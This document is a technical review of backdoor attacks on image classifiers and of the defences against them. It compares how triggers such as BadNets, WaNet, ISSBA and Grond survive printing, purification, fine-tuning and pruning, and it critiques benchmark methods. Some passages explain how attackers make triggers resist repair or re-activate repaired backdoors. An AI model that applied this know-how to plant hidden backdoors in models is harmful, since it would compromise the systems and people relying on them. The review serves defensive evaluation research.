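WaNet seems to do best, but its clean accuracy is too low for the comparison to be reliable. Its food model classified only 38% of clean images correctly before printing and 16% afterwards. If the model also assigned many clean photographs to the target class, a high ASR wouldn't be evidence that the warp still triggered the backdoor.

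The BadNets result is easier to interpret, and it shows that a visible trigger isn't necessarily robust. On the dog photographs, the model gave 86% of the triggered pictures their true class. The patch may have moved away from where the model had learned it, or cropping may have removed it.

In this test, the victim's classifier usually didn't recognise ISSBA's trigger after printing, even though ISSBA's encoder follows the design of StegaStamp, which was designed to survive printing and photography. StegaStamp depends on a decoder trained to recover the message from a distorted picture. ISSBA's victim has only an ordinary classifier, and nothing requires it to recognise the encoder's traces after printing.

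Wang, Chen and colleagues also applied blur, JPEG compression and random noise digitally. They report that faint triggers were the most sensitive to these changes, and that fixed visible patterns also failed when the blur was wide. They used JPEG quality settings from 1 to 30 out of 100, much harsher than is normal for photographs, so their JPEG results are weak evidence of whether triggers survive ordinary compression.

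The same paper introduces an attack that uses image-editing software to add a natural object, such as a red flower beside a dog. After printing, the flower trigger had an ASR of 95% and a clean accuracy of 81%. The attack's inventors had an interest in showing that it works, but it makes sense that a recognisable object would survive changes in position or scale that defeat a small fixed patch.

### Cleaning images before classification

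Someone who uses a model through an online service can't prune or fine-tune it, but can alter the images they send. A simple method, ShrinkPad, shrinks an image by a few pixels and pads it back to its original size at a random position, which moves a patch away from its usual place. More elaborate methods damage a possible trigger and then rebuild the picture with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise.

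*BDFirewall* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) directly compares triggers under the same treatment. One of the defences tested, ZIP, transforms an image to disrupt any trigger and then uses a diffusion model to restore the lost content. The table shows the ASR remaining after ZIP on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. Without ZIP, every attack had an ASR of at least 87%.

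| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 81.1% | 74.9% | 80.1% |
| Blended | 29.3% | 17.7% | 14.4% |
| ISSBA | 1.4% | 0.9% | 6.0% |
| WaNet | 32.2% | 43.7% | 8.7% |
| BppAttack | 3.4% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Input-Aware | 14.1% | 31.7% | 87.1% |

ZIP removed almost all of ISSBA's effect, although the backdoor had resisted ordinary fine-tuning in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated BadNets in those tests, but its trigger largely survived ZIP. A trigger can therefore be robust to model repair without being robust to changes in the input, and vice versa.

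ZIP also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 11 to 17 points for the six attacks in the table, far more than most of the repairs discussed earlier.

BDFirewall itself uses a different operation for each kind of trigger. One network finds a patch and another paints over it. A third network estimates a faint overlay so that the defence can subtract it. The last stage adds a little random noise and removes it with 20 steps of a diffusion model. Li, Zhu and colleagues tested these stages separately on CIFAR-10, with clear results for BadNets and WaNet:

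| Treatment | BadNets ASR | WaNet ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 89.7% |
| Finding and painting over a patch | 0.9% | 89.7% |
| Light noise and diffusion | 95.0% | 1.4% |

Light noise and diffusion also brought BppAttack down to 1.0%, but left Blended at 53.1%. The WaNet model classified 84.5% of its cleaned images correctly, so the treatment did more than replace one error with another. These results are much stronger evidence of fragility than ZIP's. It is puzzling that ZIP, the heavier treatment, left WaNet at 32.2% on the same dataset. Perhaps ZIP preserves the displaced edges when it rebuilds an image, but the experiments don't test this.

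The order of the stages matters too. When noise and diffusion came first, BadNets ended with an ASR of at least 25%, compared with 2.4% in the intended order. Li, Zhu and colleagues explain that diffusion smooths the sharp boundary that the first network uses to find the patch.

With all three stages applied in the intended order, the ASR of all six attacks fell below 5% on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy fell by roughly two to six points. These results may overstate how well the defence works against patches and overlays, because its networks were trained on artificial triggers of the same general kinds. The noise stage needs no examples of triggers, so this concern applies less to WaNet and ISSBA.

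### Can augmentation prevent a model from learning a trigger?

A self-supervised encoder learns from unlabelled images. In the common version considered here, it is trained to produce similar features for two randomly altered copies of the same image. A user can then train a small classifier on those features. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, argue that this training makes it hard to plant triggers that resemble the alterations.

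They call an encoder F perfectly trained if

s(F(A₁(x)), F(A₂(x))) = 1

for every image x and every pair of augmentations A₁ and A₂ in the training set of augmentations. The similarity s equals 1 only when the features are identical. Now suppose a trigger T is itself one of these augmentations. Putting T in place of A₁ gives F(T(x)) = F(A₂(x)), so the triggered image has the same features as an ordinary altered copy. A classifier that receives only these features must give both images the same label, which makes a backdoor impossible.

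This argument assumes perfect similarity for all images and all augmentations, and a trigger that is exactly one of those augmentations. It also assumes that the encoder remains perfectly trained. The theorem shows that an encoder that satisfies the definition can't contain such a backdoor, but an attacker who can retrain the encoder, the kind Zhang and colleagues consider, can make it stop satisfying the definition.

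WaNet and ISSBA don't strictly meet the assumptions either. The augmentations listed in the supplement to *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* include crops, flips and colour changes, but no elastic warps like WaNet's or hidden text like ISSBA's. Zhang and colleagues therefore claim more loosely that real encoders learn to ignore many small changes beyond the ones used in training. In their test, an encoder trained with SimCLR, a standard self-supervised method, had difficulty separating warped images from ordinary augmented ones.

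The attack results fit this claim. When Zhang and colleagues planted the WaNet trigger by retraining encoders, its average ASR was 10.9%. ISSBA's was 11.0% on an encoder trained on ImageNet. Both are near chance for ten-class tasks. A patch trigger reached 96.9%, but through a different attack method, so the trigger may not account for the whole difference. The ISSBA result also calls for caution because a different way of planting hidden noise might work better. *GhostEncoder* (2023) proposes an attack on self-supervised encoders that, like ISSBA, hides a different trigger in each image.

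An invisible trigger can avoid the problem if the attacker designs it to differ from the augmentations. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, Zhang and colleagues trained a network to make slight colour changes unlike those used in the encoder's training, and reached an average ASR of 99.1%. On encoders trained with CIFAR-10, the typical change was only about four levels on the 0–255 scale, estimated from the reported PSNR. In their own tests, the ASR stayed near 100% under simulated camera noise, but ranged from 12% to 61% without the training term that separates the trigger from the augmentations. The full version also kept a high ASR under most levels of JPEG compression.

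The theorem doesn't carry over directly to supervised classifiers, because their training doesn't require an image and its altered copy to have identical features. Classifiers are trained to predict the label attached to each image, and the attacker chooses the label for triggered images.

A related limit applies when the trigger and the augmentation are indistinguishable. Suppose an attacker flips 10% of the training images from left to right and gives them the target label. The victim's training then flips each image with a probability of one half. Flipped images now make up half the data, with 5% of the total carrying the attacker's label and 45% their true labels. The proportions are the same for unflipped images, so whether an image is flipped doesn't help the model predict its label.

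WaNet avoids this conflict because ordinary crops, rotations and flips don't reproduce its exact warp, and its noise mode assigns true labels only to images with altered versions of that warp.

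## How far the benchmark results can be trusted

Most of the evidence that WaNet is easier to remove than BadNets comes from tests on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18-type network and 5% or 10% of the training data poisoned. Real models often work on larger photographs and use other architectures, and an attacker may poison far less of the data. Such changes can shrink the difference between the two attacks, and in one test BadNets was the easier one to remove.

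### Larger images and more classes

Xu and Koffas repeated part of their comparison on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, and on ImageNet200, which has 200 randomly chosen ImageNet classes with images 224 pixels wide. They used three repair methods. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR).

| Dataset | Attack | Before repair | FT-SAM | I-BAU | CLP | Average after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
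| GTSRB | BadNets | 100% | 0.5% | 29.2% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| GTSRB | Blended | 100% | 0.2% | 38.3% | 0.0% | 12.8% |
| GTSRB | WaNet | 99.8% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 18.1% | 6.2% |
| GTSRB | Input-Aware | 99.7% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 14.6% | 5.0% |
| GTSRB | BppAttack | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| ImageNet200 | BadNets | 91.0% | 2.2% | 26.1% | 64.9% | 31.0% |
| ImageNet200 | Blended | 95.6% | 0.4% | 30.8% | 23.4% | 18.2% |
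| ImageNet200 | WaNet | 100.0% | 0.7% | 47.3% | 99.8% | 49.2% |
| ImageNet200 | Input-Aware | 100.0% | 0.7% | 15.2% | 84.5% | 33.5% |
| ImageNet200 | BppAttack | 92.7% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.3% | 2.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the same three methods left BadNets at an average of 42.6% and WaNet at 1.3%. On traffic signs, the two differ by only about four points, and on ImageNet200, WaNet keeps more of its effect than BadNets.

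The reversal comes from I-BAU and especially CLP, which barely weakened WaNet. FT-SAM brought all five attacks to 2.2% or less, so a defender using it would not have seen the reversal. I-BAU and CLP also each lowered the BadNets model's clean accuracy by about ten points, but they lowered the WaNet model's by only 5.6 and 4.1 points respectively. Harsher pruning with CLP might have removed more of the WaNet backdoor, since Wu and colleagues found that CLP's results depend heavily on its pruning threshold, and Xu and Koffas kept the default.

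Xu and Koffas changed more than the images. They used ResNet18 for the traffic signs but a newer network, InceptionNeXt-Small, for ImageNet200. They also cut FT-SAM to 25 epochs there, because its normal schedule reduced clean accuracy to 46.5%. They list a 3 × 3 patch for BadNets and no larger one for ImageNet200. If they kept that size, the patch shrank from 0.9% of the image to about 0.02%, which would help explain why BadNets started at only 91%. The result is good evidence that WaNet isn't fragile everywhere, but it doesn't show whether the larger images, the extra classes or the network made the difference. It also doesn't show that hidden triggers in general survive better on large images, since BppAttack was the easiest of the five to remove.

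Results conflict even on the smaller dataset, traffic signs. FT-SAM left BadNets with a 0.5% attack success rate in this benchmark, but it failed completely against BadNets in tests by Iwahana and colleagues.

*SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"; Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Over 73% of the defences were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet. Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments and found that good results on easy datasets did not carry over to harder ones. In BackdoorBench, too, most defences scored much lower on Tiny ImageNet than on the other three datasets.

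### Attacks that fail before any repair

A low ASR after repair is evidence that the repair worked only if the attack succeeded beforehand. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) used several attacks to train backdoored models of different architectures on CIFAR-10. On ResNet18, with 5% of the data poisoned, WaNet had an ASR of 98.5% and BppAttack 99.8%. On a small vision transformer, WaNet reached only 22% and BppAttack 3.5%. An ASR of 2% for BppAttack after repairing that transformer would look like a success, even though the ASR was only 3.5% before the repair.

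The results also depend on which convolutional network is attacked. With 1% of the data poisoned, Wu and colleagues found that ISSBA, WaNet and BppAttack were generally weaker on VGG19-BN than on PreAct-ResNet18 or ConvNeXt-tiny, while BadNets did especially well on VGG19-BN. VGG19-BN is the only one of the three without residual connections, the shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it. Wu and colleagues suggest that these shortcuts amplify the backdoor's signal, though they call the idea preliminary. It can't explain the failures on the vision transformer, which also has residual connections.

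Hidden triggers can also fail when the attacker poisons little. With 0.3% of the training data poisoned, Tajalli and colleagues' ResNet18 models gave these results before any repair:

| Attack | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.0% | 86.7% |
| WaNet | 87.9% | 61.0% |
| BppAttack | 4.7% | 1.0% |

For an attacker with little access to the data, this may be a bigger weakness of BppAttack than anything that happens during repair.

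Benchmark results also depend partly on the random seed. *TARE* trained eleven WaNet models with BackdoorBench's settings, changing only the seed, and three did not reach an ASR of 90%. A benchmark that trains one model per attack could easily include such a run. The simplest protection is to count a repair only if the attack was strong beforehand, and *TARE* uses a threshold of 90%.

### Poisoning rate and the repair set

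For four methods in BackdoorBench, including ordinary fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD, the attack success rate (ASR) after repair typically rises and then drops sharply as the poisoning rate goes from 0.1% to 10%. Poisoning more of the training data therefore doesn't always make a backdoor harder for these methods to remove.

The rise probably occurs because a poisoning rate of 0.1% often gives a weak backdoor in the first place. Wu and colleagues suggest that the drop occurs because a heavily poisoned model fits clean data poorly, as discussed under fine-tuning, so it makes more errors on the repair set and fine-tuning changes it more. But their example was the label-consistent attack, which poisons only the target class. An attack that takes its images from all ten classes does much less harm to any one of them, so the same explanation may not apply.

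Attacks also respond differently to changes in the poisoning rate, so testing at only one rate can give a misleading ranking. In BackdoorBench's Fine-Pruning results, BadNets was easier to remove than WaNet and Input-Aware at a poisoning rate of 5%, but harder at 10%.

By contrast, the ASR left after CLP mostly rose with the rate, perhaps because more neurons then take part in the backdoor. ANP and I-BAU worked fairly well at all five rates, except against a few attacks.

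Such differences may explain the most awkward conflict in the fine-tuning results, where ordinary fine-tuning left BadNets at 44% in one study and 1.7% in another. *TARE* reports similar results from two setups. Fine-tuning left BadNets at 1.5% in BackdoorBench's framework, with PreAct-ResNet18 and 10% of the data poisoned, but at 37% in *TARE*'s own code, with ResNet-18 and 5% poisoned. Each setup resembles one of the two conflicting studies, so neither of their results looks like a fluke. It is still unknown which of the differences matters.

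The repair set affects the loss of clean accuracy as well as the ASR. *TARE* found that Fine-Pruning a model with no backdoor lowered its clean accuracy by 3.8 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data and by 0.3 points when they had all of it. Accuracy losses measured with different repair sets are therefore not comparable, even within Xu and Koffas's study, where the size of the repair set varied between methods.

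Benchmarks also take the repair images from the same collection as the training images, which is convenient but favors the defender. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* cites work by Wei and colleagues in which repair success varied substantially with the source of the clean data. Someone who downloads a model may have to collect their own images, which will differ from the originals in unmeasured ways.

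### Under-trained WaNet models

BackdoorBench never lowers the learning rate when it trains WaNet, BppAttack and Input-Aware models, although it gradually lowers the rate for most other attacks. The settings for these three attacks schedule the first reduction for epoch 100, which is when training stops. The benchmark shortened training but kept the schedule, which *TARE* traces to the attacks' original code, where training lasted 600 to 1,000 epochs.

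To test how this affects the results, *TARE* pairs each backdoored model with a twin that has the same settings and random seed but was trained on almost no poisoned data. BackdoorBench doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so each twin's training set of 50,000 images included ten with triggers. The study rejected any twin with an ASR above 5%. Each twin then goes through the same repair as its backdoored model. Since the twin has no backdoor, removing one can't explain any change in its accuracy.

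The main experiment swapped the schedules of WaNet and BadNets on CIFAR-10. It used eleven seeds for each combination and three repairs: ordinary fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD. The last column of the table shows how many repairs reduced a working backdoor's ASR to 5% or less.

| Attack | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy before repair | Average change after repair | Backdoors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
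| WaNet | Constant (benchmark setting) | 91.5% | +1.8 points | 21 of 24 |
| WaNet | Gradually lowered | 94.2% | −0.8 points | 33 of 33 |
| BadNets | Gradually lowered (benchmark setting) | 93.7% | −0.5 points | 33 of 33 |
| BadNets | Constant | 91.1% | +2.1 points | 15 of 33 |

Repair improved the twins whenever they had been trained at a constant learning rate, regardless of which attack's settings they used. Under the benchmark's schedule, the backdoored WaNet models gained 3.1 points from repair, more than their twins did. With a falling learning rate, the gain was about 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero in this experiment.

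When a paper reports that fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD or FT-SAM improved the clean accuracy of BackdoorBench's WaNet or BppAttack models, the likely reason is unfinished training. Input-Aware has the same schedule, but *TARE* could not test it this way because none of its twins passed the 5% limit. The problem also affects published results for CGD, a newer repair method. The CGD paper reported a gain of 3.4 points for WaNet. When *TARE* reran the CGD code, the twins also gained 2.4 points, but with a falling learning rate they lost 0.4 points.

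The defense effectiveness rate (DER) hides the problem because it counts every gain in accuracy as a loss of zero. This barely affects rankings of repair methods against a single attack, since all the methods start from the same model. But it does distort comparisons between attacks, which are needed to judge whether removing hidden triggers reduces accuracy more than removing patches.

Some reported accuracy losses are misleading in the other direction. I-BAU lowered accuracy by 3.9 points in backdoored BadNets models, but by 5.7 points in their twins. A large loss under I-BAU is therefore poor evidence that a backdoor uses the same neurons as the model's normal task.

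The last column of the table shows that all 33 repairs succeeded on the properly trained WaNet models. The experiment therefore does not support the suspicion that BackdoorBench's WaNet models lose their backdoor so easily because of its training schedule. Xu and Koffas also lowered the learning rate during training, at epochs 100 and 150 of 200, and likewise found WaNet easy to remove on CIFAR-10.

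For BadNets, under-training made removal less reliable, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model with a poor clean fit loses its backdoor more easily. *TARE* describes the removal counts without investigating them, but they are a reason to doubt that clean fit alone explains why fine-tuning removes some backdoors but not others.

*TARE* also examined how ANP benefits from the way the benchmark sets its pruning threshold. BackdoorBench chooses the threshold using the measured ASR, which a defender without the trigger cannot do. With that threshold, accuracy fell by 2.5 points for the BadNets twins and 1.8 for the WaNet twins. Under a rule that never uses the ASR, it fell by 6.4 and 6.8 points. BackdoorBench's excellent ANP results for WaNet and ISSBA thus show what pruning can achieve with a well-chosen threshold, and a real defender should expect to lose more accuracy to match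 them.

### Whether a low ASR means that the backdoor is gone

An attack success rate (ASR) near zero shows that the original trigger has stopped working, but the model may still contain much of what it learned about that trigger.

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) briefly retrained repaired models on a small dataset that included a few triggered images. The repaired models quickly regained their backdoors, while models that had never had a backdoor did not acquire one from so little data. On average, ASR returned to about 82% in models repaired with ANP and about 85% in those repaired with FST, although both methods had looked excellent before the retraining. These averages cover four data-poisoning attacks, including ISSBA. Min and colleagues did not test WaNet.

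They compared these repairs with an ideal one, in which the defender has the real trigger and trains the model on triggered images with correct labels. This left the ISSBA backdoor on CIFAR-10 with an ASR of 0.5%, and retraining raised it only to 2.5%. No real defender can do this, but the result shows that ISSBA's trigger doesn't prevent lasting removal of the backdoor.

Min and colleagues explain the difference by how far each repair moves the weights. They mixed the backdoored weights W₀ with the repaired weights W₁:

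W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

The mixture runs from the backdoored model, W₀, at t = 0 to the repaired model at t = 1. With ordinary repairs, the attack success rate (ASR) was already above 20% when somewhat more than half of the mixture came from W₀, whereas with the ideal repair it stayed low until W₀ made up more than 80%. Ordinary repairs apparently stop soon after the trigger fails, so a small change in the weights back toward W₀ can make it work again.

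Their own method, path-aware minimisation (PAM), tries to push the model further. It trains on clean images and on images carrying a trigger reconstructed by BTI-DBF. At each step it calculates the gradient at

W + ρ(W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖

which lies a distance ρ back towards the backdoored model, and then applies that gradient to the current weights W. The backdoor is stronger at the shifted point, so there is more left to correct. On ResNet-18, PAM left ISSBA at 1.2%, and retraining raised it to 3.3%. On ResNet-50, it rose from 1.6% to 14.2%. That is far better than the ordinary repairs, though on the larger network some of the backdoor evidently remained.

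Retraining requires an attacker who can influence the model after its repair, for instance because the user later fine-tunes it on outside data. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) considers an attacker who cannot change the model but can make another small change to the triggered images. Its tests included WaNet. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 models repaired with FT-SAM, first with the original trigger and then with the altered one. In the third column the attacker could inspect the model's weights, and in the fourth they could only send it images and read its scores.

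| Attack | Original trigger | Altered, weights known | Altered, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.6% | 94.7% | 51.2% |
| Blended | 12.2% | 99.6% | 87.3% |
| ISSBA | 4.1% | 92.8% | 69.2% |
| WaNet | 1.0% | 95.0% | 78.7% |
| Input-Aware | 1.1% | 96.2% | 80.2% |

FT-SAM may have removed at least part of the backdoor, even though these figures alone suggest that it removed nothing. Small, carefully designed changes to an image can mislead almost any classifier, with or without a backdoor. When Zhu, Liang and Wu tried the same approach on CIFAR-10 models that had never had a backdoor, it succeeded 85% of the time with known weights and 57% with queries only. The averages for repaired models, across all attacks and repairs, were 94% and 60%. Most of the apparent re-activation on CIFAR-10 could therefore come from this general weakness rather than from a surviving backdoor.

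The evidence from Tiny ImageNet is stronger. When the attacker knew the model's weights, the altered triggers worked 71% of the time on repaired models and 40% on clean models. When the attacker could only query the model, the rates were 41% and 14%. Repaired models were clearly more vulnerable to these triggers, although the averages don't show how much of the difference comes from WaNet or ISSBA.

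Min and colleagues also altered the triggered images. To address the problem of clean models, they penalised changes that misled a model from which the ideal repair had removed the backdoor. The resulting changes raised the ASR of repaired CIFAR-10 models by 66 points on average and had little effect on clean models. This is fairly convincing evidence that ordinary repairs leave part of the backdoor in place, at least for attacks that only poison data. The evidence for WaNet is weaker because it rests on the CIFAR-10 figures, which include a high rate for clean models.

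Zhu, Liang and Wu also examined the neurons that responded most to the trigger in the backdoored model. They measured how similarly these neurons behaved after repair, on a scale where the backdoored model scores 1 and a clean model scores 0. Models repaired with FST scored notably high, while those repaired with FT-SAM and I-BAU scored lower. This fits how FST works, since it forces the final layer away from its old weights. The earlier layers may still respond to the trigger even though the final layer no longer uses their response. FST's ASR of 0.0% for WaNet in Xu and Koffas's tests therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it repaired the model more thoroughly than FT-SAM, whose ASR was 1.0%.

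### Errors that ASR and clean accuracy leave out

Even when ASR is low, a repaired model may assign triggered images to wrong classes other than the attacker's target, and recovered accuracy accounts for these errors. In Wu and colleagues' results, the share of triggered images misclassified this way was smallest on CIFAR-10, followed by GTSRB, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which is also their order by number of classes. They conclude that having more classes makes it harder to restore the correct prediction.

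Part of this pattern arises simply because a PreAct-ResNet18 model without a backdoor classifies only 58% of Tiny ImageNet's test images correctly. Even a perfect repair would therefore leave about 42% of the triggered images misclassified. Low accuracy can't explain why GTSRB came out worse than CIFAR-10, though, since clean models classify 98% of GTSRB images correctly. Comparing recovered accuracy with the same model's accuracy on the same images without the trigger would be more informative. Xu and Koffas report no recovered accuracy, so FT-SAM's 0.7% for WaNet on ImageNet200 doesn't show how many of the triggered photographs the repaired model classified correctly.

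Clean accuracy has a blind spot of its own, because it is an average over all classes. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* writes the change in overall accuracy as

ΔA = Σ w_c R_c

where R_c is the change for class c, and w_c is that class's share of the test images. With 100 equally common classes, a loss of 25 points in one class lowers the average by only 0.25 points, and small gains elsewhere can hide even that.

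A repair can be almost perfect by the usual scores and still badly damage one class. After a method called D3 repaired an Input-Aware model on CIFAR-100, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0.05% and overall accuracy had risen by 0.7 points. Yet in each of three runs, the worst-affected class lost between 24 and 26 points, which would make the repair a poor one for a user who cares about that class. If the model was trained on BackdoorBench's Input-Aware schedule, the overall gain might also be due to unfinished training.

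The affected classes varied from one repair to another and were not limited to the attacker's target, so a defender can't check just one class. The paper recommends reporting the accuracy loss of the worst-affected class and a summary of the largest losses, alongside ASR and overall accuracy. A defender can calculate these class losses without the trigger, but needs enough clean images of every class. A repair set of 1% of CIFAR-100 has about five images per class, far too few to reliably detect a 25-point loss.

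Abad and colleagues ask for harder datasets, more varied attacks and published code, and they criticise papers for leaving out computing requirements and the effect of a defence on models without a backdoor. They found that most evaluations use simple visible patches and that tests against an attacker who knows the defence are very rare. The benchmark tests of WaNet and ISSBA also lack such an attacker. Both attacks predate FT-SAM, FST and RNP, so the benchmarks measure how these triggers fare against repairs they were not designed to survive.

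## Why many hidden triggers are fragile, and whether they must be

On CIFAR-10, most repairs remove the backdoors of WaNet, BppAttack and Input-Aware. Xu et al. suggest that this is because a trigger that barely changes the image needs unusually strong responses inside the network, and repair methods find the channels that produce them. Later measurements support parts of this account. But two attacks have kept faint triggers working after many of the same repairs, so a faint trigger doesn't have to be fragile.

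### Measuring a backdoor inside the network

The most direct measure is trigger-activated change (TAC), the average change in a channel's output when the trigger is added to an image. For channel k and n clean images, it is

TAC_k = (1/n) Σ ‖f_k(xᵢ) − f_k(G(xᵢ))‖

where f_k(x) is the channel's output map, G(x) is the image with the trigger, and the bars give the Euclidean length of the difference. If the map has 4 × 4 values and the trigger raises each by 0.5, the length is √(16 × 0.25) = 2. Calculating TAC requires the real trigger, so researchers can use it to study a backdoor but defenders can't use it to find one.

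CLP prunes channels using the channel Lipschitz bound (UCLC), which covers any change in a channel's input, whether or not a trigger causes the change.

Tajalli and colleagues point out that each measure can mislead. A channel with a high UCLC may have nothing to do with the trigger, and one with a high TAC may hardly affect the model's answer. They therefore combine the two in the TAC-UCLC product (TUP):

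TUP_k = (TAC_k in the backdoored model / TAC_k in a clean model) × UCLC_k

A large trigger changes the outputs of any network, backdoored or not, and the ratio corrects for this. Suppose the trigger changes a channel's output by 6 in the backdoored model and by 2 in a clean one. The ratio is 3, and with a UCLC of 4 the TUP is 12.

### The case that faint triggers need strong responses

Xu and Koffas plotted the TAC of 512 channels in backdoored ResNet18 models and found some with far higher values than in clean models. They then removed the channels with the highest TAC. For each of ten existing attacks, at least one cutoff for removal disabled the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high.

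The ten attacks included some with visible triggers, so hidden triggers aren't the only ones that depend on a removable group of channels. If hidden triggers are more fragile, it must be because a defender who doesn't have the trigger can more easily find or disrupt the channels they depend on.

One possible reason, which Xu and Koffas call a conjecture, is that invisible triggers change the pixels less, so the attack needs more influential features to succeed. They also speculate that this applies to WaNet, Input-Aware and BppAttack. In one test, they separated the features that support the correct class from those that don't. The features that don't were especially prominent in models with these three backdoors, and less so for several other attacks. This fits the conjecture, but the attacks differ in much more than the size of their triggers.

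The conjecture also leaves open how many channels amplify the trigger. To change the model's answer, a trigger has to move the final features by some minimum amount. If the change to the image is a tenth as large, the network has to amplify it ten times as much. A few channels could do this by responding very strongly, which would give repair methods an obvious target. But many channels could also do it by each responding a little more, leaving no such target.

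### What the measurements support

Tajalli and colleagues measured several attacks under the same conditions. The table shows their results for ResNet18 models trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned. It includes Grond, the attack that Xu and Koffas designed to withstand repair. A higher PSNR means a smaller mean squared change to the image. Total change is the sum of the changes to all 3,072 colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

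| Attack | PSNR | Total change | TAC | UCLC | TUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 25.8 | 13.2 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 16.2 |
| Blended | 21.0 | 230 | 3.1 | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| WaNet | 31.5 | 46.5 | 10.7 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| BppAttack | 40.5 | 24.6 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 21.0 |
| Grond | 30.7 | 87.6 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 1.9 |

TAC fits the conjecture well. WaNet and BppAttack change the image less than BadNets and Blended, as measured by PSNR, yet their TAC is two to three times as high. Their TAC was also higher on the other three datasets at the same poisoning rate. When Tajalli and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 models with different random seeds, TAC typically varied by about 17%, too little to explain these gaps.

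UCLC doesn't separate the hidden triggers from the visible ones. WaNet's value is slightly below BadNets' and close to the 6.1 of a clean model. The attacks' ranking by UCLC also changed from seed to seed, so the small differences mean little. WaNet's channels respond strongly to its trigger, but by this measure they don't amplify changes in general unusually strongly.

TUP ranked BadNets well above WaNet on all four datasets. It also ranked BadNets, Blended, WaNet and BppAttack in the same order for every seed, so the result isn't due to chance. Yet BadNets was harder to remove than WaNet in Xu and Koffas's CIFAR-10 tests, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fragility depended only on having channels that are both sensitive to the trigger and influential.

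Part of the difficulty is that which trigger is smaller depends on the measure. BadNets changes a few pixels drastically, while WaNet changes many pixels slightly. WaNet's trigger is smaller by PSNR, which gives large changes extra weight, but BadNets' trigger is less than a third the size of WaNet's by total change. Across all the attacks, datasets and poisoning rates in the study, triggers with a smaller total change tended to have a higher TUP. This was the strongest correlation the study found between an image measure and a weight measure (95% confidence interval −0.80 to −0.47).

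That supports a version of the conjecture in which the total change matters rather than its visibility. But part of the link may come from how TUP is defined, because a small trigger hardly affects a clean model and so makes the ratio's denominator small. When Tajalli and colleagues averaged over all their image and weight measures, the correlation was only −0.24, and its interval included zero.

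It is more useful to test whether these measures predict which backdoors survive repair. Nine attacks appear both in this study and in Xu and Koffas's repair tests on CIFAR-10. The next table compares each measure with the average attack success rate (ASR) after the four pruning methods and after the five fine-tuning methods. The rank correlations were calculated here from the two sets of published results. A correlation of −1 would mean that attacks with higher values always had lower remaining ASRs.

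| Measure | ASR after pruning | ASR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| TAC | −0.85 | −0.52 |
| TUP | −0.80 | −0.73 |
| UCLC | −0.47 | −0.13 |
| PSNR | −0.37 | −0.33 |

TAC and TUP predict survival after pruning much better than PSNR does. Knowing how strongly the network responds to a trigger therefore seems more useful than knowing how small the trigger is. The comparison covers only nine attacks, though, and the two studies, which share authors, used different trained models. One of the attacks, Adap-Blend, had an ASR of only 54% before repair in the models Tajalli and colleagues measured.

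TAC predicts the results of fine-tuning less well than those of pruning, mainly because of an attack called DFBA. The attacker edits the model's weights directly so that the trigger acts through a single channel in each layer, and DFBA's TAC of 413 is by far the highest. Pruning reduced DFBA's average ASR to 5%, but two of the fine-tuning methods, I-BAU and BTI-DBF(U), left it at 100%. An extremely concentrated backdoor can evidently be easy to prune and still survive some kinds of fine-tuning.

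### Sharp loss landscapes

Another explanation is that fragile backdoors are learned in sharp regions of the loss landscape, where small changes to the weights raise the loss a lot. A slight adjustment might remove such a backdoor, while one in a flat region would tolerate larger changes. The idea is appealing because fine-tuning with a small repair set often moves the weights only a short distance.

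BackdoorBench found sharp landscapes for WaNet, ISSBA and Input-Aware, but also for BadNets, so sharpness doesn't distinguish the hidden triggers from BadNets' patch. It doesn't match the repair results either, since ordinary fine-tuning nearly eliminated WaNet but left ISSBA almost intact in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

Sharpness is also hard to compare between models. In a network with batch normalisation, multiplying a layer's weights by ten can leave the outputs almost unchanged, but a fixed-size change to those weights then has a much smaller effect, so the loss landscape looks flatter. Whether a backdoor survives repair depends more on how the loss on triggered images changes in the direction the repair moves the weights. A model can be sharp in many other directions and still keep its backdoor.

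Unfinished training of the victim model is a further possible cause, but WaNet remained easy to remove when *TARE* trained its models properly.

### Grond, an invisible trigger that survives

Grond is the clearest evidence that an invisible trigger need not be fragile. Its trigger is about as faint as WaNet's by PSNR (30.7 compared with 31.5). Its largest change to any colour value is about a fifth of WaNet's, although its total change is nearly twice as large.

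The attack's trigger is a faint pattern that already pushes a cleanly trained network towards the target class. The backdoored model then has less to learn, because it can reuse features it needs to recognise that class anyway. During training, the attacker also repeatedly weakens the channels that a pruning method would flag, which forces the backdoor to spread over many others.

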